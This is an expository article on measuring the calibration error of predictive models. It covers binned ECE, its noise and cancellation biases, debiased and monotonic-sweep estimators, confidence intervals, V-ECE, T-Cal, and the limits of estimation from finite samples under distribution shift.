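# Calibration error on finite and infinite data from the same source, and when the difference matters in deployment

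## What calibration is, and which data it is measured on

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model predicts and how often the predicted events happen. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) opens with the example of a diagnosis system that gives each of 1,000 patients a probability of 0.1 of having cancer. About 100 of them should have it; if 200 do, the system is miscalibrated.

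The concept of calibration first appeared in meteorology in the early 1970s, according to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025). In machine learning the standard reference is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), who found that the neural networks of the day were much more confident than they were accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer image models were both accurate and well calibrated. Calibration therefore varies between neural networks, and people have to measure it for each model.

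Calibration is a property of frequencies over a whole population of cases, but it is measured on a finite sample, and the model may then be used on cases from a different source. Either problem can make a reported calibration error of 0.02 misleading about the model in use, and collecting more data of the same kind removes only the first.

### The definition

Take an outcome Y that is either 1 (the patient is ill) or 0 (the patient is not). Write X for the input, here the patient's record, and f(X) for the model's predicted probability that Y = 1. The model is perfectly calibrated if

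E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the fraction of ill patients among all those to whom the model gives the same probability. Some patients who get 0.1 may have a real risk of 0.02 and others 0.3, and the condition still holds if the group's average risk is 0.1. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* stresses that calibration concerns average behavior over many inputs with the same prediction, and that no single prediction can be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself.

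Real models miss the condition by some amount. The usual summary of how much is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE(f) = E[ | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) | ].

Calibration error is the average distance between the predicted probability and the true frequency of the outcome given that prediction. This is the population value, because both the average and the frequency are taken over an entire distribution of inputs and outcomes. Some authors, including Kumar and colleagues, average the squared distances and take the square root. The result is at least as large, so published figures are not always comparable.

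Gopalan and Hu (2025), in the survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, bound the loss from acting on predictions as if they were correct. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a person who does this loses at most twice the population ECE in average payoff, compared with the best possible use of the same predictions. For an ECE of 0.03, the loss is at most 0.06. The bound assumes that the decision-maker has only the prediction to go on. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, points out that a doctor who has talked to the patient often has information that the model lacks, and then calibrated predictions may not be enough for the best decision.

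### Bins and reliability diagrams

Nobody can compute the population ECE directly from a sample. A model that outputs a continuous range of probabilities hardly ever gives the same one twice, so each "frequency given this prediction" would rest on one patient. The standard workaround is to group similar predictions into bins. In each bin the analyst takes the average prediction and the observed frequency, weights the distance between them by the bin's share of the sample, and adds up:

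measured ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b |,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the size of the sample. Here is a made-up case with 1,000 patients and three bins.

| Patients in bin | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Distance | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
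| 100 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.012 |

The measured ECE is 0.033. The high-risk patients, for whom the model is off by 12 points, account for only about a third of it, because there are few of them.

A reliability diagram plots the same table, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence (events happen less often than predicted), and points above it indicate underconfidence. This model is slightly underconfident at the bottom of its range and overconfident higher up. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of cases.

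The analyst chooses bins of equal width or equal mass, where equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. The number of bins is also a matter of convention, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores language models' forecasts, uses ten. These choices matter because a binned estimate can miss the population value in two ways, which Hanada and Futami (2026) describe in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. Sampling makes the averages in each bin noisy, and errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin.

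The canceling persists as the sample grows. If the bins stay fixed, more data brings the measured ECE closer to a binned version of the population ECE, which *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) defines separately from the ECE of a data set. For the measured ECE to converge to the population ECE itself, the bins must become finer as the data accumulate.

### Questions with many possible answers

An image classifier may choose among a thousand labels. This is usually reduced to a yes-or-no problem, which is whether the model's top label is correct. The prediction f(X) becomes the probability the model assigns to that label, called its confidence, and Y is 1 if the label is correct. Everything above then applies unchanged.

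Reducing calibration to the top answer discards information. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else from a long list. The accuracy of that 10% matters to the patient, but a check on the top answer doesn't test it. Pooling all top answers can also hide problems with particular labels, for instance if the model is overconfident when it answers "cat" and underconfident when it answers "dog". *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes a stricter condition, which must hold separately for each predicted label, and finds visibly larger miscalibration under it.

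Language models that answer in free text need an extra step to group equivalent answers, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many answers to each question and have a second model reduce each one to a short standard form. The confidence is the fraction of samples that have the most common form, and Y records whether that form matches the reference answer.

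### What a low calibration error leaves open

If half the pictures in a collection are of dogs and half are of cats, a model that gives every picture a 0.5 probability of being a dog is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Any forecast that always equals the base rate, meaning the overall frequency of the outcome, likewise has a population ECE of exactly zero.

ICLR Blogposts offers a more instructive case. A classifier gets half of its images right, and a user wants to discard the answers that are probably wrong by keeping only those with confidence of at least 0.5. Compare three sets of confidences, all perfectly calibrated:

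- 0.5 for every image. The user discards nothing and accuracy stays at 50%.
- 0.6 for half of the images and 0.4 for the rest. Accuracy on the images kept is 60%.
- 0.8 for half of the images and 0.2 for the rest. Accuracy on the images kept is 80%.

The difference is in discrimination, the ability to rank likely cases above unlikely ones. A model can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. If the confidences in the last case were 0.9 and 0.7 instead, the ECE would be 0.30, yet a cutoff of 0.8 would sort the images just as well. But a user who trusted the confidences and wanted 80% accuracy would see that they average 0.8, keep every image, and get 50% accuracy.

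For this reason, some studies do not judge a model on calibration error alone. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models used as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) and log loss, both of which penalize uninformative forecasts. It uses ECE as a secondary check.

A model with a low ECE can also have large errors for a small group. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the average much. At a specialist clinic, those patients might be most of the intake, and the same model would have a large calibration error. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement because it requires calibration within every group in a specified collection.

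### Four data sets, four calibration errors

That example generalizes because ECE is defined as an average over a distribution, so a model's calibration error depends on the distribution. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar et al., 2022) makes this explicit by including the distribution in its notation, so that one formula applies to both training data and fresh data. Four data sets matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

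| Data | What it consists of | What one can know about calibration error on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | The labeled cases on which the developers fitted the model | Easy to estimate, but often far too low |
| Held-out sample | Labeled cases from the same source that played no part in training | This is the usual measured calibration error |
| Source distribution | Everything that source could ever supply, in effect unlimited data | A fixed number that nobody observes |
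| Deployment distribution | The inputs and outcomes the model meets in use | The number the user needs, often with no labels to estimate it from |

Measuring calibration on the training sample can be misleading. Carrell and colleagues found networks that were almost perfectly calibrated on their training data but badly overconfident on fresh data from the same source. They call the difference the calibration generalization gap.

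The other three are linked by a simple identity. Call the measured calibration error minus the population calibration error on the source distribution the estimation gap. Call the population calibration error on the deployment distribution minus that on the source distribution the shift gap. Then

deployment error = measured error − estimation gap + shift gap.

This is pure bookkeeping, since the source value cancels out. It is useful because different evidence bears on each gap.

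Suppose 10% of patients at hospital A have a disease, and a model gives every patient a probability of 0.1. Its population ECE at A is zero. In a test on 400 held-out patients, 48 (12%) happen to be ill, so the measured error is 0.02, all of it estimation gap. Hospital B, where 30% of patients have the disease, then adopts the model. The calibration error at B is 0.20, so the shift gap is also 0.20. The measured error minus the estimation gap plus the shift gap is 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.20, the error at B. If hospital A had tested four million patients, the measured error would have been very close to zero, which is correct for A, but the error at B would still be 0.20.

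More source data can shrink only the estimation gap, for a fixed model and with suitably fine bins. The shift gap is a difference between two population values, and the size of the test sample appears in neither. (More *training* data is another matter, since it produces a different model.)

Both gaps can be positive or negative. The shift gap can be zero even when the model's errors have changed, because ECE ignores their direction. For example, a model that overstates every risk by five percentage points at the source and understates every risk by five points in deployment has an ECE of 0.05 in both settings. A correction fitted at the source would make its deployment predictions worse.

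EuroSCORE is a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between the average prediction and the overall frequency, so it was at least 1.5 percentage points at the start and at least 4.8 at the end. Sampling noise cannot plausibly explain a change of that size in so much data. Discrimination showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that tracked only how well the model ranked its patients would have missed the worsening calibration.

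Such drift is easy to miss. Hullman expects that people who use models in fields like medicine commonly check calibration before deployment, on data from the training or test distribution, but only sporadically afterward. If she is right, most users have estimated the source value but not the shift gap.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers sort changes of distribution by what changes and what stays the same:

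- Under covariate shift the mix of inputs changes while the chance of the outcome given the input stays the same, as when a model moves to a hospital with older patients whose risk at any given age is unchanged.
- Under label shift the base rates of the outcomes change while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. Moreo gives the example of a classifier for lung X-rays when a pandemic makes a viral pneumonia far more common.
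- Under concept shift the chance of the outcome given the same input changes, for instance because better care after surgery saves patients who would once have died.

The type of shift alone does not determine how large the shift gap is. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that covariate shift need not damage calibration. Different types of shift also tend to occur together. In the EuroSCORE data, the average age of patients rose, which changed the inputs, while anesthesia, surgery and postoperative care improved, which plausibly lowered the risk for any given patient. A hospital could have detected the rise in age from its admission records alone, but it would have needed to know which patients died to detect any drop in risk.

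## How a finite test set misstates calibration error, and how to correct it

Sampling noise and canceling inside bins, the two problems with binned estimates, pull the estimation gap in opposite directions. To separate them, call the ECE that the same bins would give on unlimited source data the binned error. Then

measured ECE − population ECE = (measured ECE − binned error) + (binned error − population ECE).

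Noise makes the first part positive on average, and canceling makes the second part zero or negative. So a measured ECE can be too high or too low, and sometimes the two parts offset each other.

### How noise pushes the estimate up

At hospital A, the model correctly gives every patient a 0.1 probability of being ill. In tests on 400 patients, the share who are ill has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015. The share is 12% in some tests and 8% in others, and over many tests the deviations from 10% average out to zero. But ECE uses absolute differences, so 12% and 8% both count as an error of 0.02. The average measured ECE is therefore above zero, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

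With several bins, the same thing happens in each one. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is tested on n cases, split into B equal-mass bins, and the variance v of the outcome given the prediction is about the same in each bin.

1. Each bin holds n/B cases. Its observed frequency minus its average prediction is an average of n/B differences Y − f(X), each with mean zero and variance v.
2. That average has a standard deviation of √v × √(B/n).
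3. If the bin is reasonably full, the average is roughly normally distributed. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is, on average, √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times its standard deviation.
4. Every bin has the same expected distance, and the weights of the bins add up to one. So

expected measured ECE ≈ 0.8 × √v × √(B/n).

With 15 bins and v = 0.16, which corresponds to predictions near 0.2 or 0.8, the expected reading is 0.8 × 0.4 × √(15/n). This gives 0.039 for 1,000 test cases, 0.012 for 10,000 and 0.004 for 100,000. Halving the expected reading takes four times as much data, and using 60 bins instead of 15 doubles it.

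The overstatement gets smaller as the true error grows, because noise around a large gap rarely changes the gap's sign, so the ups and downs do cancel. Suppose a model is off by the same amount everywhere, with v still at 0.16 and 15 bins. A normal approximation gives these expected readings:

| True error | Expected measured ECE, n = 1,000 | Expected measured ECE, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
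| 0.02 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

With 1,000 cases, a perfect model and one that is off by two percentage points everywhere have almost the same expected reading. Individual readings have a standard deviation of roughly 0.008, so one test could hardly distinguish the two models. The table also shows why subtracting 0.039 from every reading doesn't work in general. That would be right for the perfect model, but it would turn a nearly correct 0.101 into 0.062.

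The size of the overstatement also depends on accuracy, through v. With 1,000 cases and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected measured ECE of 0.048 if its confidences are all near 0.6, and 0.021 if they are all near 0.95. This difference can distort comparisons between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found a nearly linear relationship between ECE and error rate in a set of related image classifiers, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

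### How binning pushes it down

If a model overstates some risks in a bin by 0.05 and understates equally many by 0.05, the errors cancel and the bin's distance is zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any model and any set of bins, the binned error is at most the population error, and that splitting the bins further can raise the binned error but never lower it.

For any fixed set of bins, a model can have a binned error of exactly 0 and a population error of at least 0.49. This happens when all its predictions lie in a narrow band around 0.5 and, within each bin, the event always happens for roughly the lower half of the predictions and never for the upper half, with the cut placed so that the bin's overall frequency equals its average prediction. The true frequency at every prediction is then either 0 or 1, while the model predicts about 0.5. A real model is unlikely to behave like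 this, but no fixed set of bins would reveal the problem, so ruling it out requires assuming that the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction.

A milder version seems to occur in practice. Kumar and colleagues took an image classifier that was 64.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. They recalibrated it by adjusting its probabilities with a function fitted on 20,000 held-out labeled images. They used another 5,000 images to choose equal-mass bins and 25,000 to measure the error. The calibration error was around 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins, an increase they report was statistically significant. These figures are root-mean-square errors, but the absolute ECE also rose with the number of bins. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the results were too noisy to show whether absolute ECE did the same.

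Noise also raises the reading as the number of bins grows, so anyone who repeats this exercise has to allow for it. On 25,000 images, a perfectly calibrated model with v = 0.16 would have an uncorrected root-mean-square reading of about 0.010 with 15 bins and 0.025 with 100. A rise in the reading is evidence of hidden error only to the extent that it exceeds what noise would add.

### Simulations in which the true error is known

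Errors cancel when there are few bins, and noise builds up when there are many. Finding out which problem dominates for realistic models requires cases where the population error is known. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, built such cases from the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three image collections. For each classifier, they fitted one smooth curve to how often each confidence level occurs and another to how often answers at that level are correct. Together, the curves determine the population root-mean-square calibration error. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets of a given size from the curves, applied each estimator to all of them, and compared its average estimate with the known error.

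Equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins, which were the usual choice at the time. Image classifiers tend to be very confident, so equal-width binning puts most cases in the top bin and only a few in each lower bin. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smaller for ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, but it also depends on the model's true calibration curve, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

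The bias can lead to choosing the wrong recalibration method. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used curves fitted to the real data to find which of three common methods gave the lowest error. Choosing by the standard binned estimate gave the same method in 3 of 10 cases, about as often as choosing at random would. Choosing by their own estimator, the monotonic sweep described below, did so in 7 of 10. Ten cases are not many, and the comparison may favor the sweep somewhat because the fitted curves always rise with confidence, as the sweep assumes.

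They also simulated how often a test that falsely flags 5% of perfectly calibrated models would detect miscalibration. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. These figures are a rough guide because they come from one family of calibration curves with evenly spread predictions. Even so, a test set of a few hundred cases cannot support a claim that a model is calibrated to within one or two percentage points.

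### Subtracting the noise

The most direct correction estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it. This is easier with squared distances than with absolute ones. If a bin holds n_b cases, sampling noise adds about v/n_b to its squared distance on average, whatever the true gap is. The bin's weight is n_b/n, so each bin adds v/n to the total and B bins add B × v/n. Since the observed frequency provides an estimate of v, the analyst can calculate

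debiased squared error = Σ (n_b / n) × [ (observed frequency − average prediction)² − observed frequency × (1 − observed frequency) / (n_b − 1) ].

Here is the calculation for the 1,000 made-up patients from the previous section:

| Patients in bin | Squared distance | Noise correction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 |
| 300 | 0.0025 | 0.00063 | 0.00187 |
| 100 | 0.0144 | 0.00220 | 0.01220 |

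The correction lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.047 to 0.042. In the low-risk bin, it removes almost all of the squared gap, because the gap is one percentage point, about what chance would produce among 600 such patients. It barely changes the 12-point gap among high-risk patients.

Meteorologists devised this estimator, and Kumar and colleagues worked out how much data it saves. They considered a model that outputs only B different probabilities, none of them too rare, and asked how many cases are needed to estimate its squared calibration error to within half the true value. The number grows in proportion to B for the uncorrected estimate, but only with the square root of B, apart from a logarithmic factor, for the debiased one. Going from 15 to 1,500 bins therefore takes about ten times as much data with debiasing, instead of a hundred times as much. This is because the biases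 of the bins all have the same sign and add up, whereas the random errors that remain after debiasing have different signs and partly cancel.

Debiasing does not recover errors that cancel inside a bin, though it helps indirectly by making finer bins practical. The debiased estimate can be negative when a model is close to calibrated, and analysts then usually report zero. The guarantee applies only to squared error. For absolute ECE, Kumar and colleagues offer a correction that worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

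### Letting the data choose the number of bins

The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues keeps the ordinary binned formula and chooses the number of bins automatically:

1. Sort the cases by predicted probability and divide them into two equal-mass bins.
2. Check that the observed frequency does not fall from one bin to the next.
3. If it does not, repeat with three bins, then four, and so on.
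4. At the first dip, go back to the last number of bins that had none and compute the calibration error with it.

A sensible model's events should happen more often when it predicts a higher probability, so a dip is probably noise and a sign that the bins have become too small. Roelofs and colleagues argue theoretically that models trained in the standard way should have this property if data is unlimited, but it remains an assumption about any particular model. If a model's most confident answers really are less reliable than its moderately confident ones, the sweep will stop early and the coarse bins may hide the problem, so it is sensible to check the reliability diagram as well.

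In the simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, and the advantage was largest for small samples. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was less biased. The sweep still adds up absolute or squared gaps without subtracting a correction, so its average can't be zero when the true error is zero. Which estimator is better depends on how well calibrated the model is, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Roelofs and colleagues consider the difference minor, since both were consistently better than the standard estimate with equal-width bins.

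### Putting an interval around the estimate

A single estimate of calibration error, even a debiased one, doesn't show how far it may be from the true value. Error bars commonly come from the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test set with replacement and recomputes the estimate each time. This treats the test set as the population, and in the test set even a perfectly calibrated model has nonzero gaps between confidence and accuracy. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that when the calibration error was small, bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than they should.

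Their alternative is an interval for the root-mean-square error. For the top answer, it works as follows:

1. Divide the predictions into bins and compute the residual Y − f(X) for every case.
2. In each bin, multiply the residuals of every pair of different cases and average the products. Two different cases have independent noise, so the expected product is the squared gap of the bin with no noise term to subtract.
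3. Average over the bins, weighted by size, and estimate the variance of the result.
4. Form the usual interval around the estimate, with an adjustment because the error cannot be negative. Include zero only if the estimate lies below the threshold expected for a calibrated model.
5. Take square roots of both ends.

The estimate's random error shrinks like 1/√n for a miscalibrated model but faster for a perfectly calibrated one. Step 4 therefore needs a separate rule for zero calibration error, because a single formula would be wrong in one of the two cases.

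The method assumes that the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction and that the number of cases in every bin grows with the sample. In simulations with only 100 cases, the 90% intervals had the intended coverage. They were also shorter than those from two other valid methods, especially when the true error was small.

Such intervals can help show whether one calibration method is better than another. In one application, a neural network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of images in a hundred categories. Recalibrating it with temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with a single parameter, gave a calibration error of 5.2%, with an interval from 4.3% to 6.0%. A special training loss gave 7.7%, with an interval from 6.8% to 8.4%. These two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. A second training loss gave 5.6%, and its interval overlapped heavily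 with that of temperature scaling.

The other model predicts Alzheimer's disease and had an estimated error of 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated, while the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a developer whose interval includes zero can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the test data. That is true, but this data is also compatible with an error of 8%. The upper end of the interval matters more to a user, because a developer could always get an interval that includes zero by testing on very few patients.

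### Estimating from below with a learned recalibration function

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun et al., 2026) proves that no estimator of absolute ECE is unbiased for every model. Its example is a model that always predicts 0.5 for an event whose true frequency is θ, so the population ECE is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimator computed from n yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth, so none can equal |θ − 0.5| for every θ, because that function has a sharp corner at 0.5. Some bias is therefore unavoidable, but the analyst can choose its direction.

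Binned estimates tend to be too high in small samples because the same outcomes determine both the size of a gap and its sign. V-ECE takes the sign from other data:

1. Split the test set into five parts.
2. On four of them, fit a recalibration function that maps the model's prediction to a better one. By default, this is temperature scaling followed by a correction learned with decision trees.
3. For each case in the fifth part, check whether the function raises or lowers the model's prediction. If it raises it, record Y − f(X), and if it lowers it, record f(X) − Y.
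4. Repeat until every part has been the fifth one, and average all the recorded values. If the average is negative, report zero.

Suppose the model gives a group of patients a probability of 0.80 and 68% of them are ill. If the function correctly lowers the prediction, each ill patient contributes 0.80 − 1 = −0.20 and each healthy one contributes 0.80. The average is 0.68 × (−0.20) + 0.32 × 0.80 = 0.12, which is the true gap. If the function wrongly raises the prediction, the average is −0.12. For a calibrated group, the average is zero whether the function raises or lowers the prediction. Mistakes in the function can therefore only lower the expected result. Before the last step, which replaces negative values with zero, V-ECE is on average no higher than the population ECE, although a single estimate can still be too high by chance.

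The function only has to get the direction of the miscalibration right. It will often get it wrong where the model is nearly calibrated, but mistakes there have little effect on the estimate. The same method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, whereas ordinary ECE combines them.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 binary classifiers for tabular data. They fitted a calibration curve to each classifier's real outcomes and drew new outcomes from the curve, so the true error was known. The typical classifier had an ECE of only 0.012. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the error in roughly 70% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in about a third or fewer. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true absolute ECE.

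For squared error it recovered less than half, since there the function must also get the size of the correction right. It is unclear whether V-ECE beats the debiased estimator on squared error, because the main text reports a significant advantage but an appendix table shows no significant difference. The case for V-ECE is stronger with more than two classes, where bins are impractical for checking the whole set of probabilities. It was the most accurate of the five estimators tested, although its typical estimate of the absolute error was only about 70% of the truth.

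Kernel methods also avoid bins. They estimate the frequency at each prediction from nearby cases, giving closer cases more weight. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in large samples, the bias of its kernel estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/n for squared error and for the calibration error that corresponds to log loss. In the V-ECE comparison, an earlier kernel estimator overestimated calibration error almost every time.

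### Which estimator to use

The right choice depends on what data the user has and what the number is for.

- **Only a published ECE is available.** Compute 0.8 × √v × √(B/n) and compare. For a classifier's top answer, accuracy × (1 − accuracy) is a safe upper value for v if the model is calibrated. With 90% accuracy, 15 bins and 2,000 cases, the result is about 0.02. A reported ECE of 0.02 would then be compatible with perfect calibration, but also with a real error of a percentage point or more.
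- **The predictions and outcomes are available, and the goal is one good estimate.** Use equal-mass bins. The debiased estimator is the better choice for a model that is probably close to calibrated, for instance because someone has just recalibrated it. The sweep is better for a model that is probably well off, especially if the sample is small. If the two disagree a lot, the sample is probably too small for either.
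- **The goal is to show that the error is small.** Use the upper end of the interval from Sun and colleagues, if smoothness is a reasonable assumption. It limits the root-mean-square error and therefore the absolute ECE too, which is never larger. V-ECE is the wrong tool here because it tends to err on the low side.
- **The goal is to show that a model is miscalibrated, or there are many classes.** V-ECE suits both, since noise in the recalibration function cannot inflate its expected value. To rule out chance, the user still needs a measure of its sampling error.
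- **The goal is to rank models.** An upward bias that all models share does no harm, and Berta and colleagues found that some simple estimators ranked yes-or-no classifiers better than V-ECE did. If the models differ a lot in accuracy, however, the bias differs too, and it is worth checking that the ranking holds up with other numbers of bins.

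## What no finite sample can establish about calibration

A model with continuous outputs hardly ever makes the same prediction twice, so all the estimators in the previous section pool cases with similar predictions, using bins, a kernel or a fitted function. Pooling helps only if the outcome occurs about as often when the model predicts 0.310 as when it predicts 0.311, and nothing in the data guarantees that.

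### Two worlds with the same data

Take a model whose predictions are spread evenly over a narrow band around 0.5, and consider two ways the world might be:

- Each outcome is a fresh random draw with the predicted probability. The model is perfectly calibrated and its population ECE is 0.
- The band consists of a trillion tiny cells. In each cell the event either always happens or never does, and a coin flip settled which one long ago. The true frequency is 0 or 1 everywhere while the model predicts about 0.5, so its population ECE is about 0.5.

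In a test on 10,000 cases, the chance that some two cases fall in the same cell is about 1 in 20,000. If none do, the outcomes look like independent coin flips in both worlds, so any estimator will give the same answer on average in both and must be off by about 0.25 in at least one. Ten million cases would be enough to identify the second world, since they would include about 50 pairs from the same cell, whose outcomes would always match. But if the cells were small enough, ten million cases would not be enough either.

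Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the general result for squared ECE. If a model's outputs cover some interval around a value c, then for every estimator and every sample size the worst-case bias is at least c(1 − c)/2. This is half the difference between the two worlds, because the second has a squared error of c(1 − c) when predictions are near c. They also prove that a suitable estimator converges to the true value for any fixed model as the sample grows. However, we can't tell from the data how many cases it needs to get close.

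### T-Cal and the need for smoothness

Detecting miscalibration runs into the same problem as measuring it. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a test falsely flags at most 5% of calibrated models, its worst-case chance of missing a model with a calibration error of at least 0.1 is at least 95%, however large the sample. A test that ignored the data and flagged models at random 5% of the time would do as well in the worst case. This remains true even if the calibration curve, which gives the true frequency at each prediction, is continuous, because a continuous curve can still oscillate arbitrarily fast.

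Detection becomes possible with a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the prediction can change. For moderate smoothness, the condition is

|gap(a) − gap(b)| ≤ L × |a − b|^s,

where L is a constant and s measures smoothness. With s = 1, the gap has a maximum slope. For yes-or-no outcomes, the smallest error that a test can reliably detect then shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(4s+1)), and Lee and colleagues prove that no test can beat this rate. Halving the detectable error takes 5.7 times as much data if s = 1 and 8 times as much if s = 0.5. If the test covers the whole set of probabilities for ten classes, it takes about 90 times as much even with s = 1.

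Their own test, T-Cal, achieves the best rate if s is known. The version for unknown smoothness loses only a logarithmic factor and works as follows:

1. Divide the range of predictions into 2 bins, then 4, then 8, and so on.
2. For each division, compute a debiased squared calibration error, which averages zero if the model is calibrated.
3. Compare it with the values that a calibrated model would produce by chance. Simulating outcomes from the model's own predictions gives a suitable threshold.
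4. Report miscalibration if any division exceeds its threshold, with thresholds strict enough to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%.

Coarse divisions catch broad errors, and fine ones catch errors that would cancel in wide bins. The guarantee of detection assumes smoothness and predictions spread fairly evenly over the range. The second assumption is doubtful for image classifiers that are nearly always confident. The limit on false alarms needs neither assumption, so an alarm is good evidence of miscalibration. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only to someone who accepts both assumptions and has a large enough sample.

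Lee and colleagues ran the test on an ImageNet classifier after several kinds of recalibration, using 40,000 images. A version with a measured ECE of 0.62% passed, while one with 0.63% failed. In a CIFAR-100 example, a version with 1.84% passed and one with 1.57% failed. They attribute such reversals to noise in the measured ECE, but the CIFAR-100 versions were also given different tests. The version that failed output only a few distinct probabilities, so they could use a test that compares each probability directly with the observed frequency.

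### Making the model output fewer values

ECE is straightforward to estimate when a model outputs only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and each value has hundreds of test cases. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that guaranteeing a low ECE without assumptions about the distribution requires roughly this kind of model. If a procedure fits a model to n cases with a strong enough guarantee of low ECE for every distribution, then with high probability the model's outputs for most cases take at most n² different values. This limit is loose, but it rules out any model with a continuous, strictly rising output, such as logistic regression.

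Rounding an existing model's outputs discards any information they carried about the difference between patients at 0.26 and 0.34, who both get 0.3. The guarantee also covers only the rounded model. A hospital that tests the rounded predictions and then uses the original ones is again relying on a binned calibration error, in which errors within a bin may have canceled.

### Assuming smoothness, or enforcing it

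For a model with continuous outputs, the mildest useful assumption is probably that the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) use this assumption in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* to derive a certified upper bound on ECE. They fit a step-shaped calibration curve to one part of the data, penalizing its total movement up and down. They then average the distance between the predictions and the fitted curve on the other part, and add margins for fitting error and sampling noise. The bound holds for a finite sample with a stated probability. It also holds for curves that rise and fall if a limit on their total movement is known, but no finite sample can confirm that limit.

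They also show how to avoid the assumption by adding a little random noise to the model's outputs. The calibration curve of the noisy model is a local average of the original curve, so it is smooth. If the noise has a scale of 0.01, the slope of the new curve is at most 50. That still allows the frequency to go from 0 to 1 over a range of 0.02, but it excludes the trillion cells. In their experiments, realistic amounts of noise hardly affected the classifiers' performance. However, the certificate applies to the noisy model, and a hospital that deploys it may get slightly different predictions for two identical patients.

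Another option is Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE, which needs no tuning. It sorts the cases by prediction, multiplies each residual Y − f(X) by its neighbor's, and divides the sum of the products by n. Neighbors have nearly the same prediction but independent noise, so the expected result is close to the squared ECE and never above it. The shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount that the gap between frequency and prediction rises and falls as the prediction increases. If the frequency never falls as the prediction rises, V is at most 2, so the shortfall with 10,000 cases is at most 0.0003.

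In their simulations and on product reviews, rankECE was closer to the truth than binned estimates, especially when the calibration curve oscillated. But those binned estimates weren't corrected for noise, and rankECE is itself noisy. For a calibrated model with an outcome variance of 0.16, its standard deviation over 10,000 cases is 0.0016, while a real root-mean-square error of 0.05 would add only 0.0025 to the estimate. The debiased estimator with 15 bins has a standard deviation of about 0.0001 here. RankECE is therefore more useful as a check for oscillations that binning can miss than as a replacement for bins.

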